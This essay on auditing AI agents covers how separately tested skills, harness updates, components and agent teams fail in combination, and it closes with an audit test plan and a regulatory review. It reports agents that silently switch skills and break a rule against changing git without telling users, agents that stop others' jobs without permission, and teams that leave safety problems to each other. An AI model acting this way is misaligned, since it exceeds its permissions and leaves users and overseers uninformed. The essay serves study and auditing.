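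The objection doesn't apply to the harness. A company that adds a skill, a memory or a tool to a model is combining components that have separate authors and can be switched on and off. It can therefore compare the system with and without the new component, which is how a feature interaction is defined.

A single model can also be given rules that conflict. In one of the five cases that Xie and colleagues confirmed, a user asks the model to add explanatory comments to a piece of code and return only the code, which contains a syntax error. Under one of OpenAI's rules, the model should leave alone whatever the user did not ask it to change, and under another it should produce code that runs, so it has to break one of them. It can't explain the problem either, because the user wants only code. OpenAI ranks its rules in five levels of authority, but these two are on the same level.

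*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found contradictions between principles with a different method, giving twelve models more than 300,000 scenarios that forced them to choose between values. Where the models disagreed most, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. In both studies the conflicts were between written rules, so neither had to divide a model into parts.

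The skeptic could instead propose treating the whole agent, including its harness, as one indivisible system. Franco and Gershenson do this in one of their proofs, where they count a group of agents as a single bigger agent. This is a legitimate way to avoid relying on checks of the parts, but it takes more work than checking the parts. If each of five agents can be in 100 states, the bigger agent can be in up to ten billion. A result for the whole also applies only to the combination tested, so adding one skill requires a new test.

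## Do AI agents built from separately checked parts fail in combination?

Five studies from 2026 compared agents with and without extra skills, harness updates, components or teammates. None involved an attacker, so the failures came from ordinary parts working together.

### Two skills for the same job

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the model only each skill's name and a short description until the model chooses one. If two skills do the same job, the model has to choose between them before it has been shown most of what they require.

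*One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with a skill called "checkpoint", which saves a handoff note about the state of the work. The skill forbids any change to git, the system that records versions of the code. With only this skill installed, the model saved the note and did not change git. After the researchers added a similar skill, the model used that one instead, committed the work to git, and did not mention which skill it had used. It completed the task both times, so a test of task completion would pass both runs.

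Such pairs are common. The researchers worked out which skills Claude Code would load in 20,947 public repositories, and had a language model judge a sample of similar pairs. They estimate that nearly one in four installed skills is installed alongside another that does the same job. In projects that had copied a whole collection of skills, the figure was 37 percent. Often nobody chose the pair, because a team's skills come with the project, while a developer's personal skills and plugins load in every project.

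To measure the effect, Yan and colleagues listed each skill's *core functions*, meaning requirements in its text, such as the ban on changing git, that a competent model would not meet without the skill. They then ran tasks for 312 pairs on three Claude models, with the installed skill alone, the similar skill alone, both together, and the installed skill with an unrelated one. These and further experiments took 6,368 runs.

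| Change from the installed skill alone | Similar skill added | Unrelated skill added |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that used the installed skill | −19.9 points | −5.9 points |
| Main core functions fulfilled | −2.6 points | −0.2 points |

Task completion did not fall when the similar skill was present. The loss was 2.6 points, but because the two skills overlap, even replacing the installed skill every time would have caused a loss of only 11 points. For core functions not included in the similar skill's instructions, the loss was 5.6 points.

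Even when only one skill was installed, the models left it unused in about 30 percent of runs and fulfilled only 57 percent of its core functions. A missing core function therefore does not prove an interaction. The evidence comes from comparing runs with the skill alone to runs with other skills also installed.

Most of the loss came from the agent's choice of skill rather than from conflicting instructions during the work. Runs that used neither skill accounted for 45 percent of the loss, and these runs became more common when the agent had two skills to choose from. Runs that used only the similar skill accounted for 36 percent, and runs that used the installed skill accounted for 20 percent.

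Users would rarely have noticed the replacement. The similar skill replaced the installed one in 113 runs, and only one final reply (0.9 percent) named the skill used. The model never told the user that two suitable skills were available or asked which one to use.

When a personal skill and a project skill have the same name, Claude Code gives precedence to the personal one. Google's Gemini CLI does the opposite, and OpenAI's Codex lists both, so the same two skills can produce different results on different platforms. Claude Code's rule is also less strictly enforced than the precedence table in Cisco's telephone switch. An overridden project skill disappeared from the list, but the models still found and read its files in 29 percent of runs.

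Yan and colleagues tested a small program, the *guard*, that blocks the first attempt to open the similar skill and directs the model to the installed one. In 97 percent of the runs that opened the similar skill first, the agent had not yet changed any file at that point. They tested the guard on cases in which a model had previously opened the similar skill first. After a block, the model switched to the installed skill 96 percent of the time. The guard raised fulfillment of the installed skill's exclusive core functions by 9.1 points without reducing task completion. It works only if somebody has already decided which skill the agent should use, as the experimenters had.

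The researchers also raised Claude Code's limit on the length of its skill list, because with the default, nearly all the lists shown to the largest model would have lost at least one of the two descriptions. Ordinary installations may therefore behave differently. A smaller check on Codex found a similar drop in use of the installed skill, 18.2 points.

Skills can also reduce task success when an agent has to follow several at once. In *SkillFusion*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) joined the instructions of five spreadsheet skills without editing them, and the agent did worse than with no skills. They propose merging the skills into one document beforehand and resolving the conflicts. To save work, their program first compared only instructions of the same type that could apply in the same situation. A human audit found that this filter had missed 24 incompatible pairs. A second pass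 over doubtful cases recovered 14 of them.

### Neither update, each one, then both

A harness can also change without anyone installing anything, because some agents revise their own memory, prompts, skills and tools after a task and keep the changes for later tasks. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* tests whether updates that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

In the paper's introductory example, a rule lets a group of authorized people use the bank accounts stored in an agent's memory. One update adds Bob to the group, and another stores a new account. There are four configurations to test:

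| Bob added to the group | Account added to memory | Can Bob use the account? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No, because it isn't stored |
| No | Yes | No, because he isn't authorized |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

This has the same structure as Spera's proof about two safe agents, with updates in place of agents, and the experiments look for it in practice. For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the same request with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They called a pair *eligible* only if the original harness was safe and each update alone was both safe and useful. In an eligible pair, a safety violation that appeared only with both updates counted as a compositional failure. The researchers also examined the agent's actions for evidence that the violation depended on having both updates.

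Without the eligibility rule, a bad update would count as a failure of every pair that included it. The rule excluded 443 of the 600 pairs on one benchmark, AgentDojo, so testing the updates one at a time would have caught many of the problems, but not all.

The researchers used three collections of simulated tasks in which agents have tools. They found 43 failures among the eligible pairs, and then tested a monitor designed to stop them:

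| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Failures without a monitor | Failures with the monitor | Failures when every action is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 | 1 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 | 0 |

They also tested sets of three updates, which have eight configurations. A set was eligible only if the original harness, each update and each pair were safe and useful. Fifteen of 138 eligible sets failed on AgentDojo, and three of 578 failed on Agent Security Bench. A tester who had tried every pair would have approved all 18. As in the metro train example, a conflict between two updates may still explain some of these failures, but the paper does not describe them individually.

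The percentages are a poor guide to how often real agents fail, which the researchers say they did not set out to measure. All the AgentDojo requests were versions of one refund calculation. Every AgentDojo pair combined the same new tool with one of ten memory or prompt updates, so the 22 failures are far from independent. All the experiments used one 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, in a harness the researchers assembled from several earlier systems.

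Some apparent combination failures could also be due to chance. If an agent broke a safety rule at random in 2 percent of its runs, whatever updates it had, about 2 percent of eligible pairs would appear to fail only in combination, which is more than the rate on Agent Security Bench. The researchers inspected the agent's actions, which gives some protection against this error, but they do not report how often repeating a run changed the result.

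The monitor resembles a telephone feature manager. It records groups of updates that might affect one another, including groups of three or more. When the harness changes, the monitor looks for new groups near the changed part instead of checking every combination, and a language model discards the implausible ones. If every update in a group becomes active during the same decision, a checker examines the agent's next action before it takes effect.

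This required checks on only 20 to 34 percent of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds to each task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking everything. However, the checker used each benchmark's definition of a safety violation, and the owner of a real agent would have to write one. With the monitor, the agent completed only 59 percent of the AgentDojo tasks, about the same as when every action was checked. The paper gives no figure for the agent without either safeguard, so it isn't clear how many tasks the monitor prevented it from completing.

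### A harmful component is not an interaction

Suppose an agent scores 5 points with no added components, 28 with tools, 2 with a planning instruction and 25 with both. The planning instruction lowers the score by 3 points with or without tools, and tools raise it by 23 points with or without the instruction, so the harm comes from planning alone. Someone who compared the full agent only with the tools-only version might wrongly conclude that planning interferes with the tools.

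The same four configurations as before give a measure of interaction:

interaction = both − first alone − second alone + neither

The agent scored 25 with both tools and planning, 28 with tools alone, 2 with planning alone and 5 with neither, so the interaction is 25 − 28 − 2 + 5 = 0. If the agent with both had scored 15, the interaction would have been −10, because planning would have lowered the score by 13 points with tools and only 3 without them. Removing planning from any version of the agent would reveal a constant loss of 3 points, but to discover an interaction, somebody has to test the right combination.

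Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 subsets of five common agent components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (an instruction to assess each step after taking it). On HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 23.3 out of 100 with tool use alone and 17.7 with all five components, over ten rounds of testing. On school mathematics problems, the model got 43 percent right with tool use, reasoning and reflection, and 24 percent with all five.

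The penalty shrank with larger models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 44.1 with its best subset of components and 37.2 with all five. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.6 with tools alone and 39.8 with all five, so adding the other four components made almost no difference. Liu tested only eight of the 32 subsets on Haiku. The results come from single rounds of testing, except those for the small Llama model on HotpotQA.

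To test whether interactions caused the harm, Liu fitted two formulas to the small Llama model's 32 HotpotQA scores. One adds up a fixed effect for each component, and the other also includes a term for every pair of components. The pairwise formula fitted the existing scores slightly better, as a formula with more terms will, but it was worse at predicting a score that Liu had left out. Liu concludes that the interference is mostly additive.

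The good fit owes a lot to a single component. Tool use alone accounts for about 86 percent of the variation in the 32 scores, partly because its instructions include the command for submitting an answer. The more relevant question is what happens when other components join tool use, and Liu's ten-round averages give a more direct answer:

| Added to tool use | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.3 | |
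| Memory | 22.7 | −0.6 |
| Planning | 22.2 | −1.1 |
| Structured reasoning | 21.5 | −1.8 |
| Reflection | 19.3 | −4.0 |
| Reasoning and reflection | 22.0 | −1.3 |
| All four | 17.7 | −5.6 |

The four components lower the score by a total of 7.5 points when added separately and by 5.6 points when added together. The full agent therefore does no worse than its parts would suggest, which supports Liu's conclusion. Reasoning and reflection lower the score by a total of 5.8 points separately but only 1.3 together, so if they interact, the interaction helps. Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

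Liu also found that a component's effect sometimes changed sign. In a single round, structured reasoning lowered the score when added to tool use but raised it when planning and reflection were also present. An additive formula can miss such cases even if it is right on average. For the same reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the result of removing a component from one configuration holds only for that configuration.

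A newer study, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested models with up to 550 billion parameters on long programming tasks. A planning tool made the weaker models more successful, while for the stronger ones it mainly reduced costs. Liu's study used different tasks and a different form of planning, so the two don't contradict each other, but planning is clearly not always harmful. Fan and colleagues varied planning, tools and the handling of long histories separately, so their results don't show how these interact.

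### Several agents instead of one

Developers usually test a model's safety as a single agent, but may then deploy several copies as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements on software tasks with conflicting goals. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but meeting both goals was impossible with the patients provided. The researchers measured how the agents resolved the conflict.

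The team's manager divided the program into eight modules, and its eight programmers each wrote one. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and at most 5 with the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17.

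Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. They had a language model search the transcripts for three behaviors: testing the complete program, noticing that it would harm patients, and trying to fix it. Teams did all three less often. These behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task but only 16 percent on the recommender, so most of the recommender gap has some other cause.

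Neither a group chat nor having the agents review one another's work reliably helped, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for everyone and to make one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought every model's team back to the range of a single agent. A similar combination worked on consulting proposals with Claude Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on that task.

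All of these agents were Claude models and shared the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) also tested models from OpenAI and Alibaba, and gave each agent a different person to serve. It compared these teams with a *coordinator*, a single agent that served everyone, in four simulated settings. The teams did worse overall than the coordinator in every setting, even when the agents could message one another.

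In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result and the team 30 percent. Many agents never acted, especially in large groups. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Some agents from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission. Runs in which this happened usually had better overall results, so whether the interaction was bad depended on whose job was affected.

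Another setting had a race condition like the one between Automatic Callback and Automatic Recall. A group of people shared a food order or a travel booking, and one of them had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In at least 94 percent of completed team runs, somebody had sent the request to the agent that finalized the order, but in only 47 to 67 percent of them, depending on the model, had that agent received the message by the time it acted.

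The remedies depended on the cause. For the shared budget, the researchers added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, and teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator. For the shared orders, giving a lead sole control of checkout hardly helped, because the lead could still act before reading its messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 47 percent succeeded with the lead and 46 percent with no change. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73 percent.

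When agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic, better instructions were enough to close the team's gap with the coordinator. Opus 5's agents often gave a patient a later date instead of moving someone else's routine appointment. They were then instructed to book urgent patients on the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. This raised the team's success rate from 71 to 95 percent, above the 84 percent the coordinator had achieved. Much of the team's deficit therefore came from how each agent handled bookings, and better communication alone would not have removed it.

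### Where the studies agree and conflict

The studies of skills, harness updates and teams all found losses that separate checks would have missed. Each skill worked on its own, each eligible update was safe on its own, and the models that failed as teams did better as single agents. Liu's study shows, however, that a worse result after adding a component is not by itself proof of an interaction.

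Three of the successful remedies also work the same way, by stopping the agent just before a decision takes effect. Yan and colleagues' guard acts before the model reads the wrong skill, the harness monitor before a dangerous action, and Paliskara and colleagues' block before checkout. None requires testing every combination in advance, but each needs a rule about what should happen at that point.

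The studies disagree about whether better models will solve the problem. Liu's penalty nearly vanished on the strongest model tested, but Srinivasan and colleagues found both their largest and their smallest gap with the most capable of the models they tested. Yan and colleagues found that every model used an installed skill less when a similar one was added. Yet when Opus 5 opened the similar skill first, it lost none of the core functions exclusive to the installed skill, probably because it often read both. A more capable model may cope better with extra instructions but still leave a problem to its teammates, so progress on one kind of failure is little evidence of progress on the others.

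The two studies also seem to disagree about higher-order interactions. Liu's scores could be modeled without interaction terms, even for pairs, while the harness study found 18 failures that occurred only when three updates were combined. The reason may be that Liu averaged scores over 100 questions, so a combination that caused disaster on one of them would barely change the average. The harness study looked for individual violations, as telephone engineers did when they counted interactions.

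## What does the telephone case imply for auditing an AI system?

An auditor who has to vouch for an AI agent may receive separate results for its parts, such as a safety evaluation of the model and a review of each skill. Telephone companies also had separate results for each feature, but customers could reach numbers that their screening lists should have blocked.

Systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems, holds that an accident can occur in any such system even when every component meets its specification. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this is because safety depends on how the components interact. Checking components is therefore necessary but not enough. They cite Chernobyl, where investigators found no specific component failure, but the reactor's design was dangerous.

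The example of the Boeing 737 MAX is closer to an auditor's problem. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence to approve it for the new airliner. The subsystem differed in important ways on the airliner, pilots did not know this, and two planes crashed. Not every part was working, since faulty sensor readings set off the subsystem in both crashes, but the tanker's record was still poor evidence about the airliner.

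The telephone case and the recent work on AI suggest six recommendations. Those marked *shown* have direct support from studies of AI agents, while those marked *inferred* apply a lesson from telephones that researchers have tested only partly, or not at all, on AI.

### Audit the configuration in use as well as its parts (shown)

The harness experiments found 43 pairs of updates that were safe separately but unsafe together, so reviewing each update on its own would have approved all 43 pairs.

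Testing parts separately can also lead auditors to reject a good change. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) splits revisions of agent harnesses into two parts and tests each one. In one coding case, the original harness scored 69.9 for reliability. Each part alone lowered the score, to 69.1 and 68.0, but the two together raised it to 72.6. The interaction is 72.6 − 69.1 − 68.0 + 69.9 = 5.4 points. The complete revision beat each part alone in six of eight cases, and in the other two, one part alone did slightly better.

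A configuration includes the model version, the permissions, where each skill is installed, and any software that connects the parts. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) examines protocols that agents use to call tools and delegate work. Suppose a program called a bridge connects a protocol that requires the user's consent before a sensitive action with one that has no consent step. A request sent through the bridge can then avoid the consent step.

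Zheng and Zhang modeled five such combinations and checked 21 safety properties. A model checker found violations of 20, and they report that analyzing the protocols individually could not have detected any of these. That is partly because many of the properties concern the bridge, which exists only in a combination. The protocols were also flawed individually, with 33 violations among them. The models include attackers but only two or three agents, so finding no violations would not have proved that a larger system was safe.

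### Test again after every addition (shown)

Call forwarding invalidated earlier tests of call screening, and additions to an agent can likewise invalidate earlier tests of that agent. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) measured how well agents still did earlier tasks as their harness grew. The largest losses were 5.3 percent when tools were added, 4.0 percent when skills were added and 34.7 percent when more agents were added. Some methods of adapting to new tools or skills improved results on old tasks but worsened them on new ones. An auditor should therefore report old and new tasks separately, since an average could hide a loss on either.

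Some developers already retest this way. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system for analyzing sports data that revises its own harness. Edits that are useful individually may conflict, so the system replays the approved edits together. It accepts the new harness only if that harness does about as well as the old one on test questions not used in the revision process.

Removing a component probably calls for a new test too, because another component may have come to depend on it.

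### Write down what the whole must do and who decides disputed cases (inferred)

Detecting the conflict between screening and forwarding required a statement of what screening was supposed to guarantee. An agent needs similar statements that apply to the whole system, such as "no customer record leaves the company without approval". If that rule appears only in the instructions for sending email, the agent may still put a customer's details in a calendar invitation to an outsider.

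Written rules will not settle every case. In the first telephone contest, the winning team and the organizers disagreed about many interactions even though they had the same feature descriptions. An auditor can report that two skills give opposite instructions but usually has no authority to choose between them, so somebody should have that authority before testing starts.

Kroll and colleagues warn that a critic without independence or influence may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. They add that a concern is more likely to change the outcome if the organization has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. An auditor could therefore ask the company to agree in advance and in writing which results would stop deployment.

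The closest evidence from AI is an experiment in which teams of agents did better with a written safety document and a safety lead. The experiment was about how agents divide their work, so it supports this recommendation only indirectly.

### Filter combinations, then examine the rest by hand (inferred)

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* gives a formula for how many combinations an exhaustive check would have to cover. Suppose a harness has ten memory entries, ten prompts or skills, and ten tools. If each combination includes at most one item of each type, the check would have to cover 300 pairs and 1,000 triples. One more tool would add 120 combinations.

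Examining all of these by hand would be impractical, so an auditor needs a filter. The earlier cases suggest keeping combinations in which:

- two components do the same job,
- one changes information that another uses, or
- one supplies what another needs to take a harmful action.

Someone who knows the work should then read the remaining components' instructions together and ask what would happen if all of them applied. The auditor should also examine a random sample of the discarded combinations, because SkillFusion's filter discarded 24 pairs of instructions that were incompatible. The harness monitor shows that filtering can work for agents, but it used a language model for the remaining checks, so the evidence for checking by hand comes mainly from telephone systems.

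### Record which component acted (shown)

Agents almost never told users when a similar skill had replaced the installed one. Yan and colleagues could identify the replacements because they had a full record of the agents' tool calls, including which skill files each agent opened.

They also cite a developer who asked an agent for a project's "self-improvement" skill. The agent instead ran a personal copy with the same name that targeted a different repository. The developer found out only by reading the agent's output. Yan and colleagues recommend that platforms show which copy of a skill is running and warn users when one overrides another.

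The record should also show where each component came from. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that temporary workarounds can become standing rules as an agent revises itself. Undoing a bad change then means restoring the old code and finding every skill, memory and stored result derived from the change. Connections between systems need records too. Zheng and Zhang found that no protocol specified security properties for bridges, whose actions were missing from the audit trails of the protocols they connected.

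Records are useful to an audit only if people can use them to explain what the system did. Kroll and colleagues want *traceability*, which means that investigators can trace a system's behavior back to a requirement or decision, and they warn that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none. An auditor can test for traceability by choosing a few past actions and asking the company's staff which component caused each one.

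### Keep watching in use when suppliers can add parts (inferred)

Telephone researchers expected that nobody would have a complete list of services once rival companies could add them, and that some conflicts would have to be handled during calls. The owner of an AI agent is in a similar position when plugins update themselves or a supplier replaces the model.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes this problem in HubSpot's Breeze, a service that lets businesses build their own agents. Neither HubSpot nor its customers can fully audit a finished agent before it runs, because HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

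The best time to intervene is just before an action that is hard to reverse, since restoring an earlier version of the software does not reverse a payment. The harness monitor intervened successfully at this point, but only in simulated tasks and after being given a definition of a safety violation. Telephone companies hardly used run-time methods, so their experience provides little evidence of how well such monitoring works in practice.

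### When the components are agents

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, offer guidance for an organization that controls all its agents. In one of their examples, an agent that processes new employees has to coordinate with one that grants computer access and another that sets up payroll. Each may be safe alone, but they warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They list six ways in which a group can fail:

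| Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's error spreads, and other agents reinforce it |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Agents misinterpret or lose information, or repeat a conversation without finishing the task |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking independently |
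| Deficient theory of mind | Agents make wrong assumptions about what others know, want or will do |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue reasonable individual goals but produce a poor result together |

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias can affect the audit itself. If a company uses one agent to check another's work and both use the same model, the checker may miss the errors it is meant to catch.

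The list is a useful starting point but may be incomplete. In later experiments, each agent in some teams left a safety problem to the others. This could count as a wrong assumption about teammates, but a tester looking only for misunderstandings between agents might miss it.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually moving to settings where a failure could do more harm. Because no single method is reliable enough, they suggest looking for agreement among several, such as simulations, data from actual use and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. They leave each organization to judge how serious a failure would be, and they don't cover agents that belong to different organizations.

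### A test plan for six components

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent has six components in addition to its model and basic instructions: a memory of past customers, an order database, a refund tool, an email tool, a skill for refund policy and a skill for writing style. The auditor tests the agent with none of these, with each one alone and with each pair. The auditor can then compare how the agent behaves with each pair to how it behaves with each component of that pair alone and with neither.

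The number of runs an auditor needs depends on how rare a failure the audit should catch. If a failure occurs in 1.5 percent of runs, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is 0.985^n. This first falls below 5 percent at 199 runs, so the auditor needs at least 199 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure.

| Components switched on | Configurations | Runs for one task |
|---|---|---|
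| None | 1 | 199 |
| One | 6 | 1,194 |
| Two | 15 | 2,985 |
| Total | 22 | 4,378 |

A seventh component adds seven configurations, one with the new component alone and six that each pair it with an existing one. Testing them takes another 1,393 runs. The earlier results still apply only if nothing else has changed, so if the supplier replaces the model, the auditor has to start again.

A covering array could test every pair with six configurations, or 1,194 runs. But several components would often be on together, so an auditor could not tell from a failure which pair caused it.

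The 22 configurations leave out the one that customers will use, which has all six components on. Adding it brings the total to 4,577 runs. With six components, the auditor could test all 64 combinations, including every triple, in 12,736 runs. For ten components, testing every combination would take 203,776 runs, compared with 11,144 for the plan with pairs.

Some conflicts between two components appear only when a third is present. If the policy and style skills give conflicting instructions about what to tell a customer after a refund, the conflict will appear only when the agent can issue refunds. For refund tasks, the auditor should therefore keep the refund tool on throughout and treat it as part of the base system.

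The plan would also miss:

- **Rarer failures.** Catching a failure that occurs in one run out of a thousand, with the same 95 percent chance, takes 2,995 runs per configuration.
- **Failures that develop over time.** If every run starts with a fresh memory, the test will not reveal what happens after the agent has stored hundreds of customers' requests.
- **Failures on other tasks.** An agent that handles refunds safely may still fail when a customer asks to change an address.
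- **Failures nobody recognizes.** The auditor needs a rule for what counts as a failure and a reliable way of applying it to thousands of runs.

False alarms are also likely. If the agent fails in one run out of a thousand regardless of its components, then on average one or two of the 15 pairs would fail at least once while the base system and each member alone never failed. These pairs would look like interactions, so the auditor should test the suspicious pair and its three comparison configurations again with new runs before blaming the combination.

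### What system cards, outside reviewers and regulators examine

Staufer and colleagues reviewed public information about 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They found that few safety evaluations tested the whole agent instead of the underlying model. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, which are documents where developers report safety tests and results. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found documented outside testing for three. The researchers did not run their own tests on the agents, and companies may do more testing than they publish. Even a thorough system card cannot cover every skill that a customer might add later.

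In the European Union, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It applies to models "and not AI systems", although developers should consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. They also have to monitor the model within any systems they provide. The chapter describes giving outside evaluators access to versions of the model, not to every product built on it.

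Under the Code of Practice, a developer must update its report to regulators if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include giving the model more tools and materially changing how it is built into other systems. A developer that deliberately changes the model must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. The most capable models also generally need an updated report every six months. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers these requirements far stricter than industry practice at the time. Enforcement of the underlying rules starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

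California's SB 53 has a narrower trigger. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model (roughly, one of those trained with the most computing power) or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must summarize risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, but companies may redact trade secrets, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

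When a customer installs a new skill in a coding agent, the model doesn't change, so SB 53 would apparently not require a new report. Under the European code, a new tool could require an update, but the developer may never learn about a customer's skill. The code asks developers to document how their models are integrated into other systems only as far as they know.

Both sets of rules also target very large harms. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 53's threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Most of the failures in the agent experiments, such as an unwanted change to git, would fall far below that threshold. The AI Act has separate rules for certain high-risk systems, but for ordinary agents, testing combinations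 falls mainly to whoever assembles them.

That person could still borrow the code's requirement that developers state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The shop could limit its approval to one model version and six named components, and require a new test after any change to them.

### Would such audits cost too much?

Yan and colleagues' experiments suggest that the tests need not be expensive. Their main design cost about $5,550 on one platform for 5,166 runs, or about a dollar each. At that rate, the 4,378 runs planned for six components would cost a little under $5,000 for one task. Their runs averaged about five minutes, so the plan would take roughly 370 hours of agent time, which fifty copies working at once could finish in less than eight hours.

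But the cost increases with every task, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of skills. A developer with 50 skills would need 1,276 configurations and 253,924 runs per task, costing more than a quarter of a million dollars. The objection to testing every pair is correct for an installation of that size. Removing duplicate skills and filtering the rest would help much more than buying additional runs.

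The number of runs an auditor needs also depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Yan and colleagues usually ran each combination of a model, a pair of skills and a configuration once. When they repeated 512 of these combinations, the runs agreed 88.9 percent of the time on whether the agent used the installed skill. One run per combination was enough to measure an average effect over hundreds of pairs, but it would almost always miss a rare failure in a particular pair.

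The European code requires scrutiny in proportion to risk and lets developers reuse assessments that are still appropriate. An auditor could also match testing to risk, by testing every pair of components that can move money or send private information, but only the complete configuration for harmless tasks. Most of the effort may then be human work, because people have to decide what the agent should do and investigate the failures.

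### If the whole system is tested, why study the parts?

The decision to deploy should depend mainly on tests of the complete system, because that is what people will use. In the coding case from *Beneath the Surface*, testing the two parts of a successful revision separately would have led an auditor to reject both.

But a test of the whole system reveals only the interactions it triggers. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* makes this criticism of methods that validate the complete harness, since the harness can contain two conflicting updates that no test task uses together. An auditor who knows what the parts do can write a task that combines them. In the paper's bank example, one update authorized Bob and another added an account, so someone who knew about both would think of having Bob ask for that account. A general set of banking questions might never include this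 request.

Knowing the parts also helps auditors find the cause of a failure. If the complete shop agent sends an unauthorized refund, the test does not show whether the fault lies in the policy skill, the memory or their combination. Auditors can narrow this down by switching components off, starting with those the record shows were active. Without that information, a company might remove a useful component and leave the faulty one in place.
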